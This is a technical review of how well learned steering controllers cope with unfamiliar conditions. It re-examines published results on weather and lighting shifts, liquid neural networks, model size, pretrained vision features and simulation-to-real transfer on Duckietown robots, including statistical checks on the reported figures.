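Scores fell by an average of 31.2% when the road changed from rural to urban, and by 31.0% when day changed to night. They fell by 15.2% from summer to spring, 10.3% when animals replaced cars, 9.6% from summer to fall and 6.9% from dry weather to rain. These averages combine very different networks. The BLIP-2 network's score dropped 39.4 points on urban roads but only 7.9 at night.

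The figure for rain probably comes from a single network. All the rain tests in the study's detailed results were on urban roads, so for a network trained only on dry rural roads, rain always came with another change. The exception is a BLIP-2 network that also trained on urban roads. It scored 93.1% in urban rain, 6.9 points below a perfect score, which matches the reported drop. The 31% figure for night is an average that includes much weaker networks, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that rain is the milder change.

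It is also unclear whether Mallak and Maalouf report the drops in percentage points or as percentages of the starting score. They define them as drops relative to each network's score in its training condition, which could mean either. The two measures are the same for a network that starts at 100%, but the 16-frame transformer's fall from 61% to 36.9% is 24 points, or 40% of its starting score. Any average that includes this network therefore depends on which measure they used.

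The largest single-factor drop was 84.6%, for a change from fall to spring. It almost certainly comes from the only fall-trained network the researchers describe, which learned from one recorded drive. The drop may therefore reflect training on a single drive more than the change to spring. Summer-trained networks lost far less on average in either season. The reported 67.4% drop from night to day is also hard to interpret, because the researchers describe no network trained only at night.

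### When changes combine

The average loss on urban roads at night was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone. Adding the two separate losses would give about 62%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges visible again at night.

Different streets could also explain the changes in score. The BLIP-2 network scored 60.6% on urban roads in dry daylight, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in rain. Rain might help by removing harsh shadows, but a gain of 20 points seems more likely to come from easier streets in the rainy recordings. In *Drive Anywhere*, Wang and colleagues tested four other networks in nearly the same conditions, and three of them also did better on urban roads in rain than in dry daylight. Driving the same streets in each condition would show whether the streets are responsible.

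Different roads and mixes of tests may also explain why all three networks with pretrained features scored higher at three changes than at two. One of the seven two-change tests used urban roads in dry daylight with animals, and the BLIP-2 network scored 63.6% on it. Without that test, the network's two-change average would have been 91.6%, above its 89.8% at three changes. None of the three-change tests used urban roads in dry daylight.

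Some season and time changes seemed to make each other worse. When day changed to night, performance fell by 81.0% if the season also changed from spring to summer, and by 68.8% if it changed from fall to summer. However, these figures come from networks trained in spring or fall, and the study describes only one network trained in each of those seasons, both without pretrained features. The 31.0% loss for night alone is an average that includes the pretrained networks. In *Drive Anywhere*, the score of a network without pretrained features fell from 1.00 to 0.30 on summer nights without any change of season, although the other cars were also of unfamiliar types. That 70% drop is not much smaller than the 81.0% loss. A proper test would put one network through the season change, the night change and both together.

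### Which training data helped

Mallak and Maalouf also trained the same transformer on five drives from a single condition, either summer, spring or snowy winter. Across the changed conditions, the summer network averaged 52.4%, the winter network 50.9% and the spring network 45.4%. But when only one condition changed, the winter network scored 97.95% and the summer network 65.5%, so the researchers recommend winter data when only one is likely to change.

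That comparison is misleading. The summer network was tested with night as the only change and with urban roads as the only change, but the winter network was not. The only listed condition that differs from the winter training data in a single factor replaces cars with animals. The winter network's 97.95% therefore shows that it handled animals in snow, not that it is robust to any single change.

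The benefit of more data is also smaller than the study's summary suggests. The reported gain of 11.8 points from 5 to 14 drives comes from comparing five spring drives with 14 summer drives. When both networks were trained on summer drives, the average rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The fall network averaged 51.5% after training on one drive, about the same as the summer network with five. This could mean that the choice of data matters as much as the quantity, or that one network per training set is too few to tell.

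To test the effect of more varied training data, the researchers trained the BLIP-2 network on rural night drives as well as the original daytime ones. Its score on urban roads in dry daylight rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, which they present as a benefit of more varied training. But across the 12 changed conditions with scores for both networks, the average changed little, from 90.5% to 90.1%, and seven of the scores fell. On rural roads at night with animals, the score fell from 86.2% to 80.8%, even though the new training data included rural night drives.

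Adding urban daytime drives as a third condition had a clearer effect. The score rose from 63.6% to 87.5% on dry urban roads with animals, and from 80.7% to 93.1% in urban rain. It fell from 99.1% to 94.1% on snowy rural roads. These results support recording drives on the kind of road the car will use, but not the claim that any added variety improves driving everywhere.

### How many runs are enough?

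Suppose that 60.6% and 70.1% were success rates from 100 independent runs each. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √[(0.606 × 0.394 + 0.701 × 0.299)/100] ≈ 0.131,

or about 13 points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 23, so the 9.5-point improvement could be chance.

However, the scores are probably not plain success rates, because a success rate from 100 runs has to be a whole percentage and 60.6% isn't. The researchers also measured the share of the 200 steps that the car drove before failing, as *Drive Anywhere* does with longer runs. On that measure, a car that always fails after 121 steps scores 60.5%, and so does one that completes 60.5% of its runs and fails immediately in the rest. Scores vary most when every run is either a complete success or an immediate failure, so the margin for this average can't be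 larger than for a success rate of the same size. For 100 independent runs, the margin is therefore at most 13 points and could be much smaller.

Pairing can narrow the margin further. Suppose two networks drive the same 100 routes with the same seeds, and complete 61 and 70 of them. Let b be the number of routes that only the better network completes, and c the number that only the other completes. The margin on the difference in success rates is then

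1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

where n is the number of pairs. If b is 12 and c is 3, this gives 9 points plus or minus 7.4, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. If b is 24 and c is 15, the difference is still 9 points but the margin is 12.1. Pairing helps most when both networks find the same routes easy or hard, since those routes cancel out of the comparison.

Mallak and Maalouf compared networks on the same routes and seeds, and they describe paired tests with a Holm correction for multiple comparisons. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. To reduce that chance, the Holm method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on. But Mallak and Maalouf report their main comparisons without margins or p-values, so readers can't tell which differences would pass.

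These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. If 100 episodes come from ten stretches of road, and a network always passes or always fails on a given stretch, the episodes carry only as much information as ten independent runs. The 13-point margin then grows to about 41 points. Adding episodes would narrow it only if they were on new roads.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. If a car fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. If the BLIP-2 network's 100% score in its training condition comes from 100 independent episodes, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. An hour contains about 540 episodes of 6.7 seconds, so a car with that failure rate would fail about 16 times an hour. To lower this limit to one failure an hour, a tester would need about 1,600 episodes without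 a failure, or three hours of driving.

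## Do architecture, size or pretraining make steering more robust?

Researchers have proposed three ways to make a controller cope better with unfamiliar places. The first is to use a special type of neuron that, according to its developers, leads a network to learn what causes the correct steering. The second is to make the network bigger, and the third is to build on a vision model already trained on a huge collection of images. Several researchers, many of them at MIT, have worked on all three, and their results don't all agree.

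### Neurons with a variable time constant

In a liquid time-constant network, each neuron's state changes continuously according to a differential equation. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, give an equation that, for a single neuron, is

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A.

Here x is the neuron's state, I its input, τ a base time constant, A a learned constant and f the output of a small trained network. If f stays constant, x settles at Aτf/(1 + τf), with a time constant of τ/(1 + τf). If τ is 2 seconds and f is close to 0, the time constant is about 2 seconds and the neuron settles near 0. If f is 1 instead, the time constant is 0.67 seconds and the neuron settles at 0.67A. The input therefore changes both how fast the neuron responds and the value it settles at.

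MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* describes these networks as able to "continuously adapt to new data inputs". But their weights stay fixed after training, as Zong and colleagues explain. Only f changes, so the network doesn't learn a new floor by driving over it.

Solving the equation step by step is slow, so a closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) instead uses a formula that blends two learned outputs in proportions that depend on the elapsed time.

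A neural circuit policy connects liquid neurons sparsely in four layers, loosely modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, steered a car with 19 such neurons and 253 connections. Yuan (2020) reports that the full system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network it was compared with. The 19 neurons receive 32 features from an ordinary convolutional network. If an unfamiliar floor corrupts those features, the liquid neurons receive corrupted input.

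### Does the equation find the cause?

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) argue that a network that captures the causal structure of a task from expert data can perform well even in very different surroundings. They describe liquid networks as dynamic causal models, which represent how outside inputs and internal connections change a system's state. They report that these networks "drop irrelevant features".

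However, a causal model of the neurons doesn't describe cause and effect on the road. In the earlier example, where a kerb predicts the steering as well as the lane line does, nothing in the equation favours the line. A liquid network might still learn to follow the line, perhaps because sparse wiring limits what the network can use, but showing this would require an experiment that moves or removes the kerb.

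AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Ramin Hasani, one of the developers, as saying that the lane-keeping networks focus on "the curbside and the horizon", which he calls highly desirable. That may be fine on a road where the kerb follows the lane, but it would be a problem on one where the kerb is further out.

### Noise tests on the lane-keeping version

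In 2020, Lechner and colleagues compared their small neural circuit policy with a convolutional network, an LSTM (a widely used recurrent network) and a continuous-time recurrent network with fixed time constants. They tested the controllers on recorded images (an open-loop test), then let them drive with and without random noise of variance 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The LSTM did best on the recorded images but drove badly with noise. They concluded that the neural circuit policy was more robust than much larger networks.

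This evidence is about noise and doesn't show how a network would handle a new floor. A simple neuron with a fixed time constant of half a second, receiving 30 frames a second, shrinks noise that is independent from frame to frame to about 19% of its original size, because positive and negative errors largely cancel. But if a new floor adds the same bias to every frame, the neuron passes all of it on. A network can therefore do well in the noise test by smoothing its inputs, which wouldn't help with a lasting change in scenery.

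The larger networks may also have been undertrained. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* states that the researchers didn't search the training settings exhaustively, because of the computation required, and that they used early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving. Farsang and Grosu later trained several liquid and conventional designs three times each, but compared attention maps and neuron activity, not crashes.

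### Drones flying to a camping chair

The most direct evidence that liquid networks cope with new places comes from drones rather than lane keeping. Chahine and colleagues trained networks on a human pilot's flights towards objects in a wood, recorded in summer, autumn and winter. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places: the training wood, another part of the wood, a campus lawn, and a brick patio with other chairs as distractions. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40.

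| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| Neural circuit policy | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN are also continuous-time recurrent networks, so continuous time alone doesn't explain the liquid networks' success. The CfC beat the LSTM by 27.5 percentage points on the lawn, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, and by 40 points on the patio. These differences are too large to come from chance variation between flights.

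Chahine and colleagues write that only liquid networks have this robustness and that both versions outperformed the others. On the lawn, however, the neural circuit policy succeeded on 23 flights and the LSTM on 25, too small a difference to distinguish them. The 2020 study used the neural circuit policy design for lane keeping.

In another test in the training wood, the drone started further from the chair. The CfC reached the chair on 90% of attempts from 20 metres and 20% from 30 metres, while the LSTM never reached it. There were only ten attempts per distance. The CfC's predicted flight path also changed the least in an open-loop test with altered brightness, contrast, saturation and noise.

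It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a car. The drone has to find one distinctive object near the middle of the picture and can ignore the surroundings, while a lane-keeping controller has to measure its position from thin lines that a glossy floor can hide. Some of the same researchers have since trained liquid networks in a simulator for outdoor flight (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*), but that work is also about drones.

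### A 2026 comparison, mostly open-loop

In *FLUID*, Razzaq and Zhao (2026) introduced a transformer that calculates its attention scores with a liquid-style equation, and compared about 20 designs on two tasks using driving images. They tuned each design with 150 search trials and trained it five times on different splits of the data. One task was to predict steering on 15,647 images from about 50 minutes of manual driving in the Udacity simulator. The other was to predict which of five actions a trained agent chose in CarRacing, a game with a grey track on green grass.

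| Design | Udacity: mean squared error | CarRacing: correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid time-constant, fully connected | 0.0252 | 76.4% |
| Liquid time-constant, neural circuit policy wiring | 0.0217 | 79.2% |
| CfC, fully connected | 0.0202 | 80.6% |
| CfC, neural circuit policy wiring | 0.0209 | 27.8% |
| Recurrent, fixed time constants | 0.0202 | 80.8% |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.0205 | 80.8% |
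| ContiFormer, a continuous-time transformer | 0.0188 | 50.5% |
| FLUID | 0.0174 | 80.9% |

None of the four older liquid designs beat the plain recurrent network on either task. This counts against the idea that architecture makes steering more robust, but the test wasn't a fair one. The listed settings include a sequence length of 1 for both driving tasks, so the networks received single frames. That left little use for the liquid neurons' ability to adjust their memory to the input.

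Razzaq and Zhao also tested five transformers, including FLUID, on one lap of CarRacing. The ordinary transformer left the track, although it had predicted 80.8% of actions correctly. ContiFormer had predicted only 50.5% correctly, but it followed the track closely and drifted slightly off at one sharp turn. Open-loop scores again failed to predict how well the models drove, so FLUID's lead of 0.1 points looks unimportant.

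They then changed the game's colours but not the shape of the track, and ran each transformer for ten sets of ten episodes. FLUID had the highest success rate, while the ordinary transformer and one other were below 40%. Those two had also failed the lap in normal colours, so the new colours may not be the cause. Neither closed-loop test included any of the older liquid networks.

### Twenty-one networks with the same training recipe

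Part of the case against special architectures comes from researchers who developed one. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (2022), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues suspected that many reported differences between networks came from unequal training. For lane keeping, they trained nine convolutional networks and 12 networks that divide the image into patches, such as vision transformers.

The researchers gave each network the same amount of tuning, trying four learning rates and then four strengths of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details. They trained every network for 600,000 steps without early stopping, started with a low learning rate and later cut the rate in three stages. They also varied brightness, contrast and colour at random, and added off-centre views with steering that led back to the lane.

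The recordings came from about five hours of driving in a full-size car. The researchers trained the networks on summer and winter drives and kept autumn, spring and night drives for testing. In VISTA, each network steered at constant speed for 200 runs per condition, for a total of 21,000 runs across all networks and conditions. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

No network crashed in any of the 8,400 summer and winter runs. The average crash rate was 12% in autumn, 26% in spring and 46% at night. Across those three conditions, the convolutional networks crashed in 28.6% of runs and the patch-based ones in 28.1%, so the choice between the two families made almost no difference. Individual networks' crash rates ranged from 15% to 40%.

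Lechner and colleagues concluded in 2022 that architecture would not solve the problem of distribution shift, and suggested looking at the diversity of the data. The later conference version, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2024), reports that scale is "the strongest factor" under distribution shift, whatever the architecture.

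### Where the larger networks did better

The 2022 crash counts include eight designs in two sizes, which allows a rough check on the effect of model size. The table shows crashes in the 600 runs under unfamiliar conditions and in the 200 of those runs that took place at night.

| Design | Smaller: all | Larger: all | Smaller: night | Larger: night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 239 | 220 | 118 | 115 |
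| RegNet | 142 | 156 | 80 | 96 |
| ConvMixer | 198 | 199 | 110 | 111 |
| Vision transformer | 207 | 131 | 118 | 70 |
| Swin transformer | 187 | 133 | 99 | 65 |
| MLP-Mixer | 174 | 130 | 110 | 48 |
| gMLP | 180 | 88 | 123 | 31 |
| FNet | 225 | 173 | 133 | 54 |
| Total | 1,552 | 1,230 | 891 | 590 |

The larger version crashed less often in six of the eight pairs, and the overall advantage is probably real (paired t-test, p ≈ 0.02). But 301 of the 322 avoided crashes were at night, and at these sizes scale made little difference when the season changed. The larger networks had 438 crashes in spring, compared with 465 for the smaller ones, and 202 in autumn, compared with 196.

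Size also predicts little about robustness across designs. The plain seven-layer convolutional network, with about 4.9 million weights, crashed 145 times, while the larger ResNet, which has about 21 million in its standard form, crashed 220 times. The 2024 abstract mentions networks "from small to gigantic", so its evidence may cover a wider range of sizes than these pairs.

The experiments behind "19 neurons beat far larger networks" and "larger networks cope better" barely overlap, although the two claims contradict each other as general rules. The 2020 study tested noise, while the 2022 study tested seasons and darkness and included no recurrent networks. Lechner and colleagues suggest recurrent, liquid-style mechanisms as a next step.

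Chahine and colleagues accept that size can help, but object mainly that big networks are too slow for a drone's computer. They cite a theoretical result that worst-case robustness requires at least n × d weights, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of values in each. Five hours of video at 30 frames a second, in colour images of 48 by 160 pixels, would require 540,000 × 23,040, or about 12 billion weights. The result covers the worst possible change to an input, so it can't be used to calculate how large a network must be to handle the change in scenery in spring.

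### Steering from a frozen vision model

The third approach uses a pretrained model for most of the visual processing. In *Drive Anywhere*, Wang and colleagues used BLIP-2. Such models normally summarise a whole image as one list of numbers, which may indicate that there is a road but not exactly where it is. Steering depends on the road's position, so they extracted a separate list for each patch of the image.

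The frozen model first divides the camera image into patches and calculates a score s for how strongly each patch should draw on every other. To describe patch j, the method gives every patch i a value m between 0 and 1, which is high for patches close to j. It then calculates attention shares proportional to

exp[sᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) r],

where r is a negative number. Suppose three patches have equal scores, and m is 1 for the patch itself, 0.5 for its neighbour and 0 for a distant one. With r = −2, they get 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. A more negative r concentrates the description more tightly on the patch.

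The method repeats this for every patch and arranges the results in a grid that matches the image. A small transformer learns to turn the grid into steering and speed. Wang and colleagues trained it on views generated in VISTA from about two hours of real driving. As in the VISTA 2.0 study, a program supplied the correct commands, here including commands for avoiding obstacles.

They trained on dry rural roads on summer days and tested in 14 other conditions, with 100 trials of about 20 seconds each. The scores are the share of the trial time that the car drove before it left its lane, turned too far or hit something. The last row shows a 2026 extension of the method.

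| Input to the steering network | Eight rural conditions | Six urban conditions | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional features, no pretraining | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| CLIP features, one per segmented region | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| DINO features, one per patch | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| BLIP-2 features with masked attention | 92% | 74% | 84% |
| The same, with half the patches dropped | 95% | 84% | 90% |

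Good pretrained features raised the average by almost 30 points, close to the gain in the 2026 five-factor study. But the CLIP version did worse than the version without pretraining, and scored only 72% in its own training condition. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting out each region discarded useful context, so pretraining helps only if the extraction keeps the information needed for steering.

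Masked attention scored less than a point higher on average than the simpler DINO features, doing better on rural roads but worse on urban ones. It also puts text and image features in the same format, so the researchers could replace patches that looked like trees with features for words such as "house" during training. This raised the average by a reported 5.5%, though scores fell in two rural night conditions.

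### Dropping half the patches

*See Less, Drive Better*, from January 2026, reports that the patch features repeat one another. The vision model has already mixed information across the whole image before the mask is applied. Over 10,000 frames, 17 of 64 principal components (combinations of features) captured 90% of the variation. The researchers argue that this repetition encourages the steering network to rely on accidental correlations.

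As a remedy, they keep a random half of the patches for every frame, in their usual positions, and replace the rest with zeros, both in training and in use. Most of the 6.2-point gain came on urban roads, where the score rose by about 10 points, compared with 3 on rural roads. With DINO features, the average over seven conditions with animals rose from 82.7% to 86%.

The kerb example suggests one way this could help. In that simple model, the kerb's stronger signal supplied 85% of the steering. Suppose the kerb and the lane line each occupy one patch, and training drops each patch half the time. A network that depends mainly on one of them makes large errors whenever that patch is missing. Giving both equal influence minimises the average error, so the network keeps 50% of its response on a road without the kerb, instead of 15%.

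However, the method doesn't identify which patches show the lane. If the kerb fills ten patches and the line fills one, and every patch has equal influence, the kerb accounts for 91% of the influence on steering. Real patches also contain some information from their neighbours, so dropping the kerb's patches may not hide it completely.

### Delay and tests on a real car

BLIP-2 is also slow. Wang and colleagues report about three frames a second with it, compared with 10 to 30 for networks without such a model. At three frames a second, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels more than 3 metres between commands. *See Less, Drive Better* reports a much longer time for the same method, 2.17 seconds per image for the slowest component alone.

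Dropping half the patches cuts that component to 1.11 seconds. The reported overall speed-up of 2.43 times comes from adding the percentage gains of separate components, including one that takes less than a thousandth of a second. Dividing the total time without dropping patches by the total time with it gives a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

The delay also affects how much the random choice of patches matters. At 30 frames a second, a steering error caused by losing an important patch may reverse before the car has time to respond, but at one frame a second the same error could affect the steering for a full second.

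Wang and colleagues tested their controller on a full-size Lexus on a rural test track. The training data also came from summer, but from two years earlier and different stretches of road. The controller without pretraining needed 7.3 interventions per kilometre to stay in its lane, and the BLIP-2 version needed none. With obstacles, the BLIP-2 version failed once in 50 trials, and the version without pretraining failed 46 times.

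The contrast is striking, especially because both controllers had scored 100% in simulations of these conditions. But the researchers don't give the distance driven. With no interventions in d kilometres, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 3/d per kilometre, or 3 per kilometre after a one-kilometre test.

The version with dropped patches drove the same type of car on a park road and in an underground garage in spring. *See Less, Drive Better* reports that the car followed the lane and avoided cones and boxes, but gives no intervention counts or comparison with another controller.

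### What the comparisons leave open

The 2022 study and Razzaq and Zhao's comparison, where every design had the same tuning budget, came closest to equal training effort. The 2020 study did not search systematically for the best settings, so its result could reflect how well each network suited the settings chosen.

The comparisons of architecture and size used equal training data, but those of pretraining did not. The steering networks were all trained on the same drives, but the vision models that supplied features had also been trained on vast collections of images, which probably included city streets, snow and roads at night. A condition missing from the drives may therefore have appeared in the pretraining images. That is an advantage for anyone building a car, but it makes the results weak evidence that a network can handle something it has never encountered.

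The pretrained network was also much larger. A fair test of whether size or pretraining explains the result would compare vision models of the same size with different amounts of pretraining, each feeding the same steering network. The poor CLIP result suggests that size and pretraining together aren't enough to make steering robust, but it doesn't separate their effects.

Few studies trained the same network more than once. The 2022 study gives one driving result per network, although it trained networks three times for a separate set of arcade games. *Drive Anywhere* and *See Less, Drive Better* give one score per method and condition, with no spread across training runs. The figures for earlier methods in *See Less, Drive Better* match those in *Drive Anywhere* to two decimal places, so they were probably reused instead of measured again.

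Independent replication is even rarer. Hasani, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus worked on the 2020 lane-keeping study, the drone study and the study of scale. Amini and Rus also worked on *Drive Anywhere*, and Rus on its 2026 extension. The closed-loop lane-keeping results for size and pretraining all depend on VISTA. Razzaq and Zhao, who are outside this group, found no advantage for the older liquid networks, but they ran only open-loop tests on single frames.

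Training on the conditions a controller will face may improve robustness more than changing its architecture, size or pretraining. In *Drive Anywhere*, a convolutional controller trained only on summer drives scored 14% on snowy winter roads. In the 2022 study, whose training data included winter drives, all 21 networks completed every winter run. The tasks differed in that only the first included other cars, but no change of architecture or size in these studies made a comparable difference.

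## Controllers trained in simulation and driven on real floors

Recording a person driving on many different floors and under different lights takes a long time, but a simulator can change the look of its track instantly. Several research groups have therefore trained lane-keeping controllers on synthetic images and then run them on physical tracks. The difference between a controller's behavior in the simulator and on the physical vehicle is called the reality gap. It comes partly from appearance shift, since rendered floors and walls don't look like real ones, and partly from differences in how the simulated and physical vehicles move.

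### The Duckietown track and its simulator

Most of these experiments use Duckietown, the miniature town with taped lanes. Its roads are made of interlocking tiles, and a written specification fixes their shape and the colour and size of the markings (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019, *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018*). White lines run along the edges of the road and a broken yellow line down the middle. The robot, a Duckiebot, steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. Its only sensor is a camera with a 160-degree fish-eye lens, so much of each picture can show the room instead of the road.

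Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, consider the simulator accurate in the robot's size, camera and basic motion, but less realistic in textures, light and the objects around the road. Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*, noticed that the simulated camera pointed at a different angle from the real one.

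A competition in December 2018 gave an early measure of the reality gap. The organisers ran the five entries that had driven best in the simulator on real Duckiebots, each from five starting positions. In 24 of the 25 runs, the robot covered three tiles or fewer, and the median distance was one tile. Zilly and colleagues suspect that differences from the simulator, such as the lighting and the cheering crowd in the background, contributed to the poor results.

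Controllers without neural networks also failed. One entrant, Vincent Mai, had tuned a conventional line detector, which made errors under the competition's lights. His motor settings also didn't suit the robot he was given. The reality gap also appears when a controller moves from real robots to simulation. Duckietown's own lane-following program had worked on real robots since 2016 but drove poorly in the simulator.

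### Drawing a new world for every drive

Domain randomisation means varying colours, textures, light and camera settings at random during simulated training. The experimenter sets a range for each parameter, and the simulator draws a value from each range at the start of a drive and keeps it until the drive ends. One drive may have a green floor under a dim lamp and the next a pink floor under a bright one, but the correct steering still depends only on where the robot is in its lane.

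*A Data-Efficient Framework for Training and Sim-to-Real Transfer of Navigation Policies* (Bharadhwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a Duckietown study, varied the camera's height, angle and field of view, the colours of the floor and the horizon, and the robot's starting pose. The simulator can also vary the lighting, textures, robot size and physical settings. Users choose the ranges for its dozens of parameters, so two studies that both use domain randomisation may have trained their controllers in very different simulated conditions.

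A small model shows why this should make colour uninformative. Suppose a network's steering is

f = w₁s + w₂c + b,

where s is the steering that the lane lines call for, c is the floor's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is a constant. If every simulated floor has a brightness of 0.3, the network steers perfectly whenever w₁ = 1 and b = −0.3w₂. The training error is then zero for any value of w₂, because b cancels the floor's effect. With w₂ = 0.1 radians, a real floor of brightness 0.5 adds a constant 0.02 radians to the steering. In the earlier steering model, a bias of that size moved a full-size car 0.2 metres off centre.

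Now suppose the simulator draws c evenly from 0 to 1. The constant b can cancel only the average effect, which leaves a mean squared error of

w₂² × Var(c) = 0.1² × 1/12 ≈ 0.0008,

or a typical steering error of about 0.03 radians. Only w₂ = 0 removes this error, so training pushes the network to ignore the floor's brightness.

The argument covers only what the simulator varies. If the simulator never draws a lamp's reflection on the floor, the network isn't trained to ignore one. Keeping the light fixed for a whole drive also leaves out shadows that move across the lane. Randomising too much can remove useful information. If the lines change colour, the network can no longer use yellow and white to distinguish the middle of the road from its edge.

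SAIC Moscow, one of the reinforcement learning teams in the 2018 final, had used domain randomisation. Its robot covered three tiles in one run and one tile in each of the other four, and the team concluded that its randomisation had not been enough.

### Two controllers on real Duckiebots

Almási and colleagues combined domain randomisation with preprocessing that removes most of the floor. They shrank each camera image from 640 by 480 pixels to 80 by 60, cropped out the part above the horizon, then picked out the yellow and white pixels and put them in separate channels. The network took the last five images together as input and output a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They trained it with reinforcement learning for 500,000 simulator steps, which took about 40 hours.

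On the physical track, the robot completed a lap from 48 of 50 random starting positions. It completed 38 of 50 in a simulated copy of that track, and 49 and 41 on two other simulated tracks. The researchers left out starts at the edge of the track facing outwards, from which no controller could have recovered. The success rate was 20 percentage points higher on the real track than on its copy, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the difference is probably not just luck. But the starting positions differed, and so did the time limits, which were 45 seconds on the real track and roughly 50 to 70 in the simulator.

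The 96% success rate on the real track is impressive, but it alone doesn't show how much domain randomisation helped, because the colour step already makes a plain grey floor and a plain brown one almost the same in the network's input. The colour thresholds can still fail, since a warm lamp can make a white line look yellow. Mai had to retune his competition entry because its line detector labelled some yellow lines as white and green grass as yellow.

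Kalapos and colleagues kept the images in colour. They cropped the top third of the image, shrank the rest to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last three frames. They trained one controller with randomised lighting, textures, camera settings, vehicle dynamics and road layouts, and another in the standard simulator. The table gives averages over six drives of up to 60 seconds.

| Measure | Real track: randomised training | Real track: standard training | Simulator: randomised training | Simulator: standard training |
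|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before leaving the road | 54 s | 45 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Distance driven | 15.6 m | 11.4 m | 15.5 m | 15.0 m |
| Distance in the correct lane | 7.0 m | 8.4 m | not reported | not reported |

The randomised controller stayed on the road nine seconds longer, but it drove only 45% of its distance in the correct lane, compared with 74% for the other controller. Kalapos and colleagues explain that it tended to drift into the left lane in sharp turns and then return, while the other made more serious mistakes. Domain randomisation therefore seems to have helped the robot stay on the road but not in its lane, though even this is uncertain because each controller had only six drives and no spread was reported. The randomisation also covered the robot's motion, so the extra time on the road may not be due to varied colours.

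Even without domain randomisation or any real images in its training, the controller drove reasonably well when the light was good and there were no distractions beside the road.

### Translating real and simulated images into one code

Domain randomisation widens the range of training data to try to cover conditions on the real track. Image translation instead uses pictures of the real track to make the simulated and real images given to the steering network more alike.

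A common design is UNIT, short for unsupervised image-to-image translation. It has one encoder for simulated images and another for real ones, and both compress images into codes of the same format. Two generators turn the codes back into images, one in the simulated style and one in the real style. Training teaches the system to rebuild each image from its code, and to translate it into the other style so well that another network can't distinguish the result from original images in that style. The encoders share some of their weights, which makes them more likely to give a left-hand bend the same code whether it is simulated or real.

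The steering network then learns from the codes of simulated images, for which an expert program supplies the correct steering. On the robot, the encoder for real images produces the codes, and the steering network stays the same. Nobody has to label a real image or find its simulated counterpart.

These training goals don't guarantee that translation keeps the lane in the same place in the image. On a track with identical lines on both sides and as many left bends as right, a translator that mirrored every image could rebuild its inputs perfectly and produce convincing pictures, but the robot would steer the wrong way. Shared weights make this less likely, and Duckietown's yellow and white lines help because mirroring puts them in the wrong order. A smaller shift of the lines would be harder to notice.

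Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni (2022), in *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compared the image translator UNIT with domain randomisation. They trained the steering with DAgger on 163,840 examples labelled by an expert program, and trained UNIT on 1,024 simulated and 1,024 real images. On the physical track, each controller made two drives of up to 60 seconds, one on the inner loop and one on the outer.

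| Training | Average time on the track | Average tiles in the correct lane |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 60 s | 20 |
| UNIT | 60 s | 18.5 |
| Neither | 1 s | 4.5 |

Both methods reached the 60-second limit, so the test can't show which is more reliable. The difference of 1.5 tiles is weak evidence too, because the researchers tuned the robot's speed separately for each method. The last row probably contains a misprint, since 4.5 tiles would take over 13 seconds at the randomised controller's pace.

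Lőrincz and colleagues conclude that such methods are necessary, but Kalapos and colleagues' unrandomised controller lasted 45 seconds. Cropping is one likely reason for the difference. Lőrincz and colleagues list only shrinking and rescaling the image, so their network's input still included the room above the horizon, where the simulator shows a blue sky. Their translator learned to replace the room with sky, which cropping would have made unnecessary.

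Bharadhwaj and colleagues matched the codes more directly. They trained an encoder in the simulator and froze it, then trained a copy on real images until a small network could no longer distinguish the copy's codes from the simulated ones. They then fine-tuned the whole system on real demonstrations. It needed 230 of them to reach the same imitation error as a system trained without the simulator on 1,250, though low imitation error doesn't guarantee good driving.

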